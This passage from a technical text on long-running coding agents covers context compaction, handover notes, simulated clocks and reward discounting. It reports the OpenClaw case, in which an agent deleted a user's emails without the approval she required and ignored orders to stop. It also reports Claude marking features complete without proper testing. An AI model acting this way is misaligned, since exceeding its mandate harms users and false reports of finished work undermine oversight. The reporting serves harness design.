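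## Rebuilding what the agent knows after a gap

When the developer's answer arrives at 09:40 on Tuesday, the harness still has Monday's complete session log, but the model retains nothing from that session. Any information it needs from Monday has to go back into its context window as text, and the log may not fit.

Suppose the agent takes a step every 30 seconds and each step adds 3,000 tokens to the log, mostly file contents and test output. Monday's 25 minutes then produce 150,000 tokens. If the context window holds 200,000, the harness can reload the whole log on Tuesday, but the agent has room for only 16 more steps, or about eight minutes of work. By 10:20 the log has grown to 390,000 tokens, almost twice the size of the window. The harness can then reload only part of the log, and that part usually has to be chosen before anyone knows what the model will need.

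### Four ways to bring back the past

| Method | What the model receives | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reloading the full log | Every message and tool result | Exact wording, including failed attempts | Room to work |
| Compaction | A summary in place of older text | The thread of the work | Details the summary left out |
| Fresh start from notes | An empty window, the task and files from earlier sessions | Whatever someone wrote down | Everything else |
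| Searching the log | A short introduction and a way to fetch old events | Everything, in principle | Whatever the agent doesn't think to look for |

Reloading the log is the simplest choice for a short run, but it has drawbacks even when the log fits in the model's context window. A colleague may have changed a file since the agent read it on Monday, but the old copy in the log looks the same as a file the agent has just read. Models also use long inputs less well. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models underused information in the middle of a long text and did worse as the text grew.

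Most coding agents therefore rely on compaction. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all have a language model summarize the text once it reaches a set length. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, found compaction in 9.7% of sessions. It was more common in Codex (18.4%) than in Claude (4.5%), which fits Codex's shorter context. Sessions with compaction averaged 3.7 compactions, and the top 1% of them had 33 or more. Most compactions happened in the middle of the agent's work rather than at a user's request, so people rarely have a chance to check the summary before the agent uses it.

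Better summaries can't fully solve the problem. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the harness has to write the summary before the next question arrives, so it can't choose the contents to suit that question. Suppose the developer said on Monday to leave business accounts alone, but the summary is the same as it would have been if nobody had mentioned them. The agent then starts Tuesday with the same input in either case, and nothing in that input can make it treat business accounts differently between the two.

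Each later compaction works from the previous summary, so it can't recover what that summary left out unless the harness goes back to the log. If every compaction lost one instruction in ten at random, four compactions would leave 66% of the instructions and 33 would leave 3%. Real losses aren't random, since an instruction prominent enough for one summary will probably make it into the next.

The timing of a summary matters too. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to request compaction when it finishes a stage of the work, instead of waiting until the window is full. Training starts with examples whose timing and summaries have been corrected, then uses reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks. When the experimenters ignored the trained agent's requests for compaction, it solved fewer tasks.

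The model also has to be good at choosing what to keep. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, regardless of its compaction budget. Anthropic says later Claude models are better at choosing what to keep.

Anthropic's Managed Agents has a call, `getEvents()`, that fetches any stretch of the session log, such as the few events before a particular action. The harness can shorten or rearrange those events before the model reads them without permanently losing anything, because the originals stay in the log.

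Search only helps if the agent suspects that something is missing. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five compaction methods using four models from early 2026 on three sets of long tasks, including PaperBench, in which agents reproduce AI research papers. One method saved the full text to a file before compacting it, so the agent could look up anything it had lost. Neither this method nor any other consistently beat the agent's ordinary summaries. The result makes sense for forgotten prohibitions, because an agent that doesn't know about a rule has no reason to search for it.

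### Lost prohibitions and lost reasons

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* cites earlier studies in which compaction often lost users' constraints. For example, a summary might drop an instruction to leave the checkout page alone or to ask before pushing code. A benchmark that mainly checks whether the agent built the right features could miss this.

The agent may not notice the loss either. It can infer from a finished feature's code and tests that someone asked for the feature, but a prohibition it has obeyed leaves no trace in the project, and neither does a rejected approach once the agent has deleted the code. In an account of using Claude for scientific computing, Anthropic recommends recording failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. Its example is a note that one equation solver was unsuitable because the system was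 too stiff, meaning that the solver would have needed impractically small steps. If the note said only "switched solver", the agent could switch back in the next session because it wouldn't know why the first solver was rejected.

A dropped constraint doesn't always lead to a violation, since the agent may never have occasion to take the forbidden action. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which tests the problem by adding invented side constraints to public datasets, warns of unauthorised tool calls, disclosure of information the user wanted withheld, and skipped verification steps. An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context window. *Governance Decay* distinguishes rules deleted by compaction from rules that remain but get less of the model's attention because the text is long. Gamage (2026) blames this diluted attention for agents increasingly breaking "don't" instructions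 as conversations grow. An engineer can find out which has happened by searching the exact input of the model call that broke the rule. If the rule is missing, the harness has to put it back. If it is there, a longer memory won't help, but repeating the rule near the end of the input may.

### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check another inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. It began clearing the inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. She had to run to the computer hosting it and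 end the processes.

Yue wrote that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*). When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it, and it admitted to trashing and archiving hundreds of emails.

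That reply seems to contradict her explanation, but it is weak evidence because her question had just restated the rule. She also raised another possible cause, telling a commenter that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which came after the deletions had begun. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the compaction explanation to Yue and doesn't present it as established. The summary that the model received would show whether the rule was in it.

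If Yue is right, her weeks of testing couldn't have revealed the problem, because a small inbox never fills the context window. A team can test for this by giving the agent a harmless rule, forcing a compaction and checking whether the agent still follows the rule.

AutoCompact keeps the original task unchanged when it summarises the rest. This is sensible but wouldn't have been enough here, because Yue gave the instruction partway through other work. The same applies to the shop developer's 16:10 message about business customers. The harness should copy every instruction from an authorised person, word for word, into a list outside the text it summarises, and add that list to the model's input after each compaction. Tom's Hardware notes that rules in OpenClaw's memory file effectively survive compaction, and the agent wrote Yue's rule there after the damage.

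Gemini CLI also checks its own summaries, which takes an extra model call. It was the only agent in *Inside the Scaffold* that did so. But a model may fail to follow a rule even when the summary preserves it perfectly. OpenClaw could not have emptied the inbox if its permissions had blocked all deletions until Yue approved a list.

### Notes for the next session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to one staffed by engineers who work in shifts, each with no memory of the previous shift. The company gave Claude Opus 4.5 a short request to build a copy of claude.ai and ran the model in a loop across many context windows. Even with compaction on, the results fell short of a production-quality app.

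Claude failed in two main ways. Sometimes it tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the basic app working again. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that several features worked, and declare the whole job done.

Anthropic's solution was to have the first session prepare files for all the others. It called this session the initializer agent and the later ones coding agents, although they differed only in their opening prompt. The initializer created four things:

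- A feature list, which expanded the short request into more than 200 testable features. One was that a user could open a new chat, type a question, press enter and get a reply. Each entry had a category, a description, steps for testing it and a field called `passes`, which started as false.
- A progress file, `claude-progress.txt`, in which each session recorded what it had done.
- A setup script, `init.sh`, which started the development server.
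- A first Git commit, so that later sessions could see what had changed and undo it.

Sessions had been looking around and declaring success too early, so the feature list gave them something to check completeness against. Coding agents could change only the `passes` field, and a strongly worded prompt told them not to remove or edit the tests. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to alter or overwrite it than an ordinary text document.

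Claude was prompted to work on one feature per coding session so that it wouldn't attempt everything at once. It had to end each session by committing its code with a descriptive message, updating the progress file and leaving the project clean enough for another developer to start something new.

Each new session began with a fixed routine:

1. Check which directory it was in, since it could edit files only there.
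2. Read the progress file and the recent Git history.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important unfinished feature.
4. Start the development server with `init.sh` and test the basics. For the claude.ai copy, this meant opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply.
5. Begin the new feature only after that.

Step 4 is easy to skip when the notes list everything as working. But the previous session might have left an unnoticed bug, and building on top of it would make it harder to find. The notes could also be wrong, because Claude often marked features as complete without testing them properly. It did much better once it had browser tools and instructions to test the site as a user would, but it still missed some bugs, partly because it couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes.

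Anthropic reports no success rates for this harness, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. Anthropic says the progress file and Git history let a session with an empty window quickly understand the state of the work, which is a plausible reason for the design as a whole. Git records exactly what changed, and the progress file can add the reasons for those changes.

### The harness of March 2026

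In March 2026, Anthropic described a successor with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds it, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and reports bugs. The agents communicate through files. Before each stage of work, or sprint, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what "done" means. In one run, the agreement for a game's level editor listed 27 criteria.

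The successor also changed how the agent handled a full context window. Anthropic calls Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish early "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix it, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. The earlier harness therefore cleared the window and started a fresh agent from a written handover. These resets took extra time and tokens and added complexity. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic could drop them and run each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6 it also dropped the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours while building a music production program.

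Newer models probably still need notes. Anthropic removed the resets meant to stop the agent from finishing early, but kept the written specification. Its runs also lasted hours without a break, in projects that nobody else was changing. After an overnight wait, a reset may happen even if the team doesn't want one, because the model has to start from whatever text the harness supplies.

It is worth retesting a harness with each new model, removing one part at a time. When Anthropic first tried to simplify its harness, it removed many parts at once. Performance fell, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered.

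### Comparing the record with the world

The November routine checks whether the project still works. In a shared project, the agent also has to find out what other people did while it was away. Even accurate notes can be out of date, so the harness should compare them with the current state of everything the next action depends on. Ordinary code can run most of these checks before the first model call. This takes little compute and doesn't rely on the model to start them.

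For the shop, the comparison on Tuesday morning might look like this:

| Recorded on Monday at 16:25 | Found on Tuesday at 09:40 | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Main branch at commit `a41c` | Three newer commits, one of which rewrites the delivery export | Merge them into the agent's branch and rerun the tests |
| Agent's branch at `7be2` | Unchanged | Continue from it |
| Issue open and assigned to the agent | Unchanged | Continue |
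| One unanswered question | The developer's answer | Add it to the list of instructions |
| No other new comments | A colleague in customer support asks for a third address | Leave it out and mention it in the pull request |
| Permission to push to the agent's branch | Permission still valid, but the access token has expired | Fetch a new token |

If somebody has closed or reassigned the issue, the agent should stop without editing anything. If someone has pushed to the agent's own branch, the agent has to read those changes before adding more, because they may be corrections. A newer instruction that conflicts with the task should override it only if it comes from someone with authority over the task. The support colleague doesn't have that authority, so their request shouldn't override the task, however reasonable it is.

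The harness should also show how old each piece of information is. If it restores the contents of a file that the agent read on Monday, it should label them with the time they were read or, better, leave them out and let the agent read the file again. Because things can change again while the agent works, it has to repeat the relevant checks just before it merges code, runs a migration or does anything else that is hard to undo.

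### Resuming on Tuesday at 09:40

Before its Monday turn ended, the shop's agent could have left this handover note:

> **Task, in the developer's words:** Let customers store a second delivery address. Change only the account and checkout code.  
> **Later instruction, developer, Monday 16:10:** Business customers keep a single address.  
> **State:** Branch `second-address` is at commit `7be2` and started from `a41c` on the main branch. In the full test suite at 16:24, 212 tests passed and 3 failed. All three failures are new tests for saving an address, which isn't finished.  
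> **Done:** The form for entering a second address is finished and is hidden for business customers.  
> **Tried and rejected:** I tried storing the address in the customer record's existing notes field, but the delivery export cuts that field at 200 characters, so long addresses lost their last line.  
> **Open question, posted on the issue at 16:25:** Should old orders show the address from the day of the order or the customer's current one? Don't change the order history until there is an answer.  
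> **Outside actions:** I pushed once and posted the question above. Don't post it again.  
> **Next step:** Find somewhere else to store the address. Stop and ask before any database migration.

The harness can fill in the commits, test results and outside actions from its own records, which are more reliable than the agent's account. Only the agent can explain why it rejected the notes field. The agent should update the note with every commit, because if it crashes, it won't be able to write one at the end.

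On Tuesday, the harness checks that the answer came from the developer and matches the open question. It then gives the model the task and instructions word for word, the rest of the note, the developer's answer that old orders keep their original address, and the differences it found overnight. This might take 2,000 tokens, compared with 150,000 for Monday's full log. The agent can search the log for any detail missing from the note.

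The agent then runs the setup script and the test suite on its unchanged branch. The result should again be 212 passes and three failures. A different result suggests a problem with the sandbox or its restored files. Next, the agent merges the three new commits and runs the suite again. Any new failure probably comes from how its work interacts with the overnight changes. Merging first would save one test run but make the two causes hard to tell apart.

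One of the overnight commits rewrote the delivery export, whose 200-character limit was the reason for rejecting the notes field. Because the note gives that reason, the agent knows to check whether the limit is still there. It is, so the approach stays rejected. If the colleague had removed the limit, the agent could have reconsidered. With a note that said only "don't use the notes field", it would have missed a solution that now worked.

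The agent records the answer about old orders, finishes the order history and looks for another place to store the address. It finds none that avoids changing the database structure, so at 10:20 it asks the developer to approve a migration.

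## Simulating days of events in minutes

Training an agent takes many rounds of attempts, and the model can learn from a round only after it finishes. If every attempt at the shop's address task took 43.5 hours, 100 rounds would take about six months, even if all the attempts in a round ran in parallel. But the agent works for only 100 minutes of each attempt, so a simulation that sets its own clock can skip the rest.

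### An event queue and a clock

The usual method is discrete-event simulation, which assumes that nothing relevant changes between events. The program keeps a queue of future events, ordered by time. When the agent is waiting, the program takes the earliest event, sets the clock to its time, applies the event, and wakes the agent if it should be notified.

```
while the run is unfinished:
    if the agent is working:
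        action = the model's next request
        clock = clock + time the model took
        apply any events that are now due, earliest first
        carry out the action and add its duration to the clock
    else if the queue is empty:
        stop
    else:
        event = the earliest event, removed from the queue
        clock = event.time
        apply the event
        add any events that were waiting for this one
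        if the event should notify the agent, wake it
```

A textbook simulation has only the last branch. SimPy, a Python library for such simulations, has functions `peek()`, which returns the time of the next event, and `step()`, which processes it. A simulation with an agent also needs the top branch, because the model takes real time to respond and events can come due in the meantime.

For the shop's run, the queue also contains the colleague's overnight commits and the comment from customer support.

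| Simulated time | Event | Does the agent wake? | Agent work that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | Issue assigned | Yes | 25 min, ending with a question |
| Monday 17:30 | Colleague merges three commits | No | None |
| Tuesday 08:50 | Customer support comments | No | None |
| Tuesday 09:40 | Developer answers | Yes | 40 min, ending with a request for approval |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Developer approves the migration | Yes | 15 min, ending with a pull request |
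| Wednesday 11:00 | Reviewer comments | Yes | 20 min, ending with a fix |
| Wednesday 11:30 | Reviewer merges the change | No, the run is over | None |

The jumps take almost no time, so 43.5 simulated hours take about 100 minutes of agent work, a speedup of 26 times. Skipping waits can't raise the speedup above this limit, which is the simulated time divided by the working time. Going faster requires shortening the work itself. If 20 of the 100 minutes were test runs, a simulated test tool could return its result at once and still add 20 minutes to the clock, which would raise the speedup to about 33 times.

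The simulation should add the developer's answer to the queue only when the agent asks the question. If it schedules the answer in advance for Tuesday at 09:40, as the table suggests, an agent that never asked anything will still get one. A fixed delay of 17 hours and 15 minutes would be right for a question at 16:25, but a question at 10:00 on Tuesday would get its answer at 03:15 on Wednesday. It would be better, for example, to answer late-afternoon questions 40 minutes after the developer next starts work, and to use a shorter delay for questions during the working day.

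### Meta's Agents Research Environments

Meta's *ARE* (Agents Research Environments), released in September 2025, applies this method to language-model agents. An environment in ARE is a set of apps and the rules that govern them. Each app, such as an email inbox or a calendar, stores its own data and has tools that either read or change that data. Some tools are available only to the simulated user or to the simulation itself, which uses them for events such as a friend's message arriving in the inbox. ARE's simulated smartphone has 12 apps and 101 tools.

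Everything that happens in ARE is an event, whether the agent sends an email, the user writes a message or a taxi company cancels a ride. The simulation creates each event, queues it, executes it and logs the result. Scenario authors link events in a dependency graph, so an event can happen only after all the events it depends on. They can schedule an event for a fixed time or for a set delay after those it depends on. For the shop, the graph would link the agent's question to the answer, and the pull request to the review comment.

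Some events only run checks. A conditional event repeatedly tests whether something is true, and can ensure, for example, that a ride is cancelled only if the agent has booked one. A validation event can end the scenario in failure, for example if the agent hasn't booked a ride within 30 seconds of the request. Oracle events list the actions a correct agent would take, and a checker compares these with what the agent did.

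An agent doesn't automatically learn about every event. The experimenter chooses one of three notification levels:

| Level | What notifies the agent |
|---|---|
| Low | Messages from the user |
| Medium | Also other people's emails and messages, calendar changes by other attendees, changes to orders, and cancelled or finished rides |
| High | Also events unrelated to the agent's actions, such as new products, discount codes and apartment listings |

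Notifications wait in a queue until the harness adds them to the model's context at the start of the next step, as Meta's *Notifications* explains. An event without a notification still changes the data, so an agent can find a new email by checking the inbox. This is useful for the shop, where overnight commits should change the code without waking the agent.

ARE's clock normally runs in real time while the agent works. The agent can check the time, pause for a set period with `wait`, or call `wait_for_next_notification` to pause until a notification arrives or a timeout passes. During either kind of pause, the simulation jumps from one event to the next instead of running in real time.

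Suppose the agent calls `wait_for_next_notification` at 10:00:00 with a three-minute timeout, at the medium level. A shop adds a product at 10:00:40 and a friend's email arrives at 10:01:30. According to Meta's *Source code for are.simulation.environment*, the wait works like this:

1. The simulation stops the real-time clock and looks up the next event, the next notification and the timeout.
2. The new product comes first, so the clock jumps to 10:00:40 and the simulation adds the product. This doesn't notify the agent, so the wait continues.
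3. The clock jumps to 10:01:30 and the simulation delivers the email, which creates a notification.
4. The wait ends and the clock returns to real time. Without the email, the clock would have jumped to the timeout at 10:03:00.

The clock jumps only when the agent calls one of these tools. If the agent repeatedly checks its inbox instead, the simulation stays in real time and each check requires a model call. ARE also has a mode that jumps from event to event throughout, but the code allows it only when the simulation plays back the correct actions without an agent.

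### Charging thinking time to the clock

A simulation also needs a rule for how much time passes while the model generates a response. ARE stops its clock when it sends a request to the model, measures how long the response takes, and then moves the clock forward by that amount. If the model starts at 10:00:00 and takes 40 seconds, and a friend cancels dinner at 10:00:25, ARE moves the clock to 10:00:40 and applies the cancellation. By then the model has already written its next action without seeing the cancellation, as could happen in real use.

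Stopping the clock keeps outages from distorting the results. If the provider refuses requests for three minutes because of a rate limit and then answers in 40 seconds, ARE counts only the 40 seconds against the agent. Meta also ran scenarios in real time and found that scores fell, largely because rate limits delayed the agents. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of smartphone scenarios built on ARE, uses the same method.

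This is fair when comparing models, but it makes an agent look more punctual than it would be in use, where outages do cause delays. A team testing its own deployment could add outages of known length to the queue as events, so that the agent faces the same outages in every test rather than whichever ones the provider has that day.

Even without outages, response times depend on the provider's hardware and how busy it is. ARE has an alternative setting that counts each action as one second, however long the model thinks. The choice of setting can decide the result. GPT-5 with high reasoning passed none of Gaia2's timed scenarios under the normal setting and 34.4% under the one-second setting. Schneider and colleagues' arcade games, described earlier, instead advanced after a set number of tokens. This makes a run easier to repeat on another machine but doesn't account for differences in speed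 between models.

The choice hardly matters for the shop, because 40 seconds of thinking is negligible next to a 17-hour wait. It matters in Gaia2 because some actions there have to happen no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

### The missing night

ARE's smartphone environment stops the clock between turns, so it doesn't simulate a user's overnight silence. The shop's agent would ask its question at 16:25 and get the answer at 16:25, before the colleague had merged anything.

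Other people's delays can still matter, because a friend's email can wake the agent after it has reported to the user, and the agent may then have to change its plan. The stopped clock is a rule of the smartphone environment, not a limit of ARE, which has a mode in which the agent continues without waiting for the user's reply. A developer could use that mode and schedule the reply like any other event. ARE's design allows scenarios that last hours or days, but Gaia2's timed scenarios last five minutes at most, partly because longer ones would be harder for people to write and check.

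### Stepping day by day

Some simulations let an agent skip to the next day with a single call. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Each tool call moves the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool, and the agent can end the day by calling `wait_for_next_day`. The simulation calculates sales once a day, and each morning the agent learns what customers bought and whether it has new email, including replies from suppliers. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents forecast world events from the news. When an agent calls `next_day`, the simulation adds that day's articles and reveals the outcomes of any questions that have been settled.

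This is simple and suits decisions that people make about once a day, such as how many drinks to order. But it removes everything that depends on the order of events within a day. If the shop's simulation delivered replies only in the morning, every wait would last overnight. The developer's answer would arrive on Tuesday, the migration approval on Wednesday and the review comment on Thursday, and the reviewer would merge the change on Friday, whereas the real run ended on Wednesday. An urgent correction sent at 16:10 would reach the agent the next morning, after it had finished the wrong feature.

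At the other extreme, *SimuHome* (2025), a simulated smart home, updates the whole house every tenth of a second because temperature and humidity change continuously. Simulating the shop's run this way would take more than 1.5 million updates, nearly all of them with no event to process. Jumping from event to event works better for office work and coding, where messages and commits arrive at separate moments.

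### Why real software is harder to fast-forward

A simulated inbox has no clock of its own, so the simulation can set its time freely. A coding agent, however, uses real databases, test suites and network services, each of which keeps time in its own way. The clock in the agent's sandbox might jump from Monday at 16:25 to Tuesday at 09:40 while only a second passes in the real world.

| What keeps time | What can go wrong |
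|---|---|
| Certificates and access tokens | The sandbox treats a token as expired while the service that issued it still accepts it |
| Timeouts | A test with a 30-second limit fails because the clock jumped while it was running |
| Caches | A cache with its own timer keeps returning Monday's data |
| Scheduled jobs | The job due at 02:00 never runs, or runs at 09:40 and records the wrong date |
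| Outside services | The code host's clock still shows Monday, so it may reject requests dated Tuesday |

Programmers can avoid these problems if they write the software for simulation from the start. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) advises that agent code should get the time and set its delays through the environment, which can supply real or simulated time. The code should never read the system clock or call a sleep function directly. It should also get random numbers through the environment, so that a developer can replay a failed run. This is good advice for a new harness, but it doesn't help a team test Claude Code or Codex as they are.

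#### Intercepting the clock

One solution is to intercept a program's requests for the time. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Apple that runs existing harnesses this way, using libfaketime to make the standard time functions return the simulated time. The simulated date appears in the harness's instructions to the model, in the output of commands the agent runs, and in the timestamps on its stored memories.

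SCLATE's clock runs at normal speed while the agent or a background job is busy, so tests and timeouts work as usual. It jumps to the next event only when everything is idle. Jung and colleagues explain that an ordinary discrete-event simulation would move the clock while tools were still running and break them. The agent doesn't have to call a waiting tool to trigger the jump, as it does in ARE.

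The scheduler also treats the agent's own background jobs as events, so the 02:00 job is no longer missed. In one run, the agent finished its work for the day and the clock jumped 15.6 hours in one real second to 02:00, when a memory program tidies the day's notes. The clock ran at normal speed for the one second the program took, then jumped another eight hours to the morning.

Jung and colleagues used SCLATE to run MetaClaw, a benchmark of 30 workdays spread over 40 calendar days. The median run took 5.9 hours of real time, a 162-fold speedup. On Gaia2's timed scenarios, the speedup was at most 4.3-fold because those scenarios last only minutes and have little idle time to skip.

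The clock's accuracy was tested by running 50 Gaia2 scenarios in both SCLATE and the original environment. Every scheduled event arrived within two seconds of its planned time, and the agents passed about equally often in both environments. This is good evidence that the clock is accurate for scenarios of a few minutes. The month-long runs have not been compared with an agent that really worked for 40 days, and I doubt anyone will do that soon because it would take so long.

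libfaketime only works on programs that get the time from the system's shared library, as all the harnesses and memory programs in the study did. A program with its own built-in time functions can still get the real time, so two programs in one sandbox could get times 17 hours apart. Interception also doesn't change the clock of a service on the internet. SCLATE avoids this problem for Gaia2 by running the app servers inside the agent's container.

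A simulation that skips 17 hours overnight in one second also misses problems that build up slowly during those hours, such as a program leaking memory or filling the disk. *LoRa and LoRaWAN simulator-cum-emulator with CAD and capture effect in Python* (2026) has a related limit. It intercepts the time functions of radio sensors' software and can find errors in the program's logic, but it may miss memory errors that appear differently on the sensor's own chip.

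How much this matters depends on the real harness. If it shuts down the sandbox overnight and restores a snapshot, as Devin's does, time in the sandbox also jumps suddenly in production, so the simulated jump is fairly realistic. If it leaves the sandbox running, the team should include at least a few tests that last a whole night.

#### Controlling the whole machine

A virtual machine lets the simulation control time for every program inside it, including those that libfaketime would miss. *Ossim* (2026) runs several virtual machines with unmodified software on a shared virtual clock and simulates the network delays between them. In preliminary tests with databases and data-processing software, its results were reasonably close to those of physical machines. But Ossim is designed to predict how a cluster of computers will perform, and a simulation of the shop would still need a way to find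 and skip idle periods.

*EmbedGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that write software for small electronic devices, controls time even more closely. It emulates the device's processor, pauses it when the emulated clock reaches a scheduled action, applies the action and continues, so a slow test computer doesn't change the timing. The clock starts at the first line of the application because the time from power-on to that line varied by five orders of magnitude between devices. A simulation of cloud agents needs a similar rule, or an agent in a slow-starting sandbox will seem slower than it is.

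Virtual machines take more effort to run than programs whose calls to the system clock are intercepted, and they have the same problem with outside services. Setting a test machine's clock forward to Tuesday doesn't change the date on a payment company's server.

#### Replacing outside services

The simulation can instead replace an outside service with recorded replies. These are fast and never have outages, but they cover only requests that someone made earlier, and their dates and identifiers can be wrong for the simulated day. More seriously, a simple recording doesn't track what the agent has changed. If the shop's payment agent pays invoice 2207 twice, the recording can return the same successful reply both times, and a test for duplicate payments will pass when it should fail.

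*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses a language model to extend recordings. The model must keep its replies consistent with rules and examples reconstructed from real traces and with a record of the current episode, and it must reproduce the errors the real service would return. When the agent asks for existing content that the traces don't include, the model makes up something plausible and notes the uncertainty.

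That is acceptable for the text of an old email. For a bank balance or a permission check, I would trust a small program with a real database much more, because it can enforce a rule such as "accept each idempotency key only once". For the shop, I would combine an intercepted clock for the harness and the tests, a local copy of the code host, and a simple simulated bank.

### How simulated people reply

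Each message from the simulated developer needs content and a time to be sent. In Gaia2, the scenario writers choose both in advance. In one scenario, the agent invites four people to a film night and tells the user which day it has chosen. The replies arrive 107, 159, 189 and 200 seconds after the message to the user. In another scenario, a friend replies one second after the agent reports to the user.

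Scripted replies are easy to repeat and check, but they fit only the conversation the scenario's author expected. ARE checks the agent's actions at the end of each turn and normally continues only if they were correct. An agent that asks a sensible question the author didn't foresee will probably fail the scenario because the script has no answer to it.

A language model can play the people in a simulation and answer unexpected questions. In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about each supplier from a web search. Only suppliers with real email addresses reply, and their replies arrive the next day. *AutoForge* (2025), which builds artificial environments for training agents, also has a model play the user. Waiting for that model took up most of the environment's running time, while the tools took almost none. Even a reply that arrives "the next morning"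 therefore requires a model call, during which the simulated clock is paused.

The people in these simulations are more reliable than real ones. AutoForge's simulated user must not end the conversation until it has stated every requirement and the agent has finished every task, unless the task turns out to be impossible. Real developers forget requirements, answer only part of a question and go on holiday. The timing of messages can also be unrealistic. ARE doesn't coordinate it with people's calendars, so a contact may write in the middle of a meeting.

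Neither ARE nor Vending-Bench compares its reply times with those of real people, so little is known about whether the delays are realistic. They seem to follow from the design of each test, lasting seconds or minutes in a five-minute scenario and one day in a simulation that advances by days. These delays are adequate for testing whether an agent can handle a late reply, but not for estimating how often it will face one in real use.

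A team can do better with its own records. It can note when each past question in its issue tracker was asked and answered, then draw simulated delays from questions asked at a similar time of day. Unanswered questions have to stay in the sample. If 10 of 200 past questions went unanswered, about 5% of the simulated ones should too.

The delay and the answer should also come from the same past case where possible. People often answer easy questions quickly and leave hard ones until they have had time to think or ask someone else. If the simulation draws the delay and the answer separately, some hard questions will get instant answers, and the agent will get too little practice at waiting for the answers that matter most.

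## Training and testing agents on work that spans days

A simulated clock can take an agent from Monday evening to Tuesday morning in about a second, but the training method's designers still have to decide how to count the wait. They could count it as 17 hours of delay, as one step among many, or as nothing. Their choice affects when the agent learns to ask questions.

### Steps of different lengths

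The usual training loop moves from state *s*ₜ to state *s*ₜ₊₁ without accounting for how long the move took. A semi-Markov decision process adds the duration. It has a set of states, the actions available in each, a reward, and the probability of each combination of next state *s*′ and duration τ. For the shop's agent, τ is perhaps half a minute when it reads a file and 1,035 minutes when it asks about old orders at 16:25 on Monday.

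The process is called "semi-Markov" because it is Markov only at the moments when the agent chooses an action. At those moments, the current state contains everything that helps to predict the future. During a wait, the time already spent waiting matters too. If the developer usually answers within an hour, three hours of silence suggest that they have gone home.

The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the reward the agent can expect from that point on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the best possible agent,

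*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of E[*r* + γ^τ × *V*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the reward earned during the step and E is the average over possible next states and durations. If every step lasts one unit of time, τ is always 1 and this is the ordinary formula.

Suppose the only reward is 1, for the merge on Wednesday, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The value of that reward on Monday at 16:00 depends on the unit used to count the delay.

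| What the discount counts | Amount in the invented run | Reward left |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed minutes | 2,610 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Working minutes | 100 | 0.37 |
| Steps | 60 (assumed) | 0.55 |
| Nothing | n/a | 1 |

Discounting by elapsed minutes halves the reward every 69 minutes, so almost nothing is left after two days. Waiting until Monday for the answer to a question multiplies the reward by 0.00003, so the agent would do better to guess, even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

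Discounting by step has the opposite fault because it ignores how long each step takes. A question reduces the reward by 1% whether the answer takes a minute or a week, so the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure. The discount also depends on how the harness divides the work into steps. Sleeping until the migration approval arrives is one step, but if the model makes the 28 checks in the polling schedule described earlier, the same wait reduces the reward by a quarter. With a step every 30 seconds, the run would have 200 steps instead of 60, leaving 13% of the reward.

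Counting elapsed time makes more sense, but 0.99 per minute is far too steep for office work. If a team thinks a feature loses 10% of its value when it arrives a week late, the factor is about 0.99999 per minute. The whole run then keeps 97% of its reward, and Monday night reduces the reward by about 1%.

### One score at the end

Published training methods for language-model agents usually avoid the problem by setting the discount factor γ to 1. The agent gets one score at the end, which doesn't depend on how long the agent took.

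A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same task. The trainer scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. It skips text that the model didn't write, such as tool results and the developer's answers.

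Under this method, a reward on Wednesday counts as much in training as one on Monday, so delay is not penalized. An attempt that takes two weeks gets the same score as one that takes two days, and an attempt with ten needless questions can score as well as one with a single good question. To discourage delay and needless questions, a trainer can subtract a penalty from the final score, for example 0.01 for each question and 0.002 for each working hour of delay. If the penalty is too high, the agent will learn to guess when it should ask.

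### Credit across a pause

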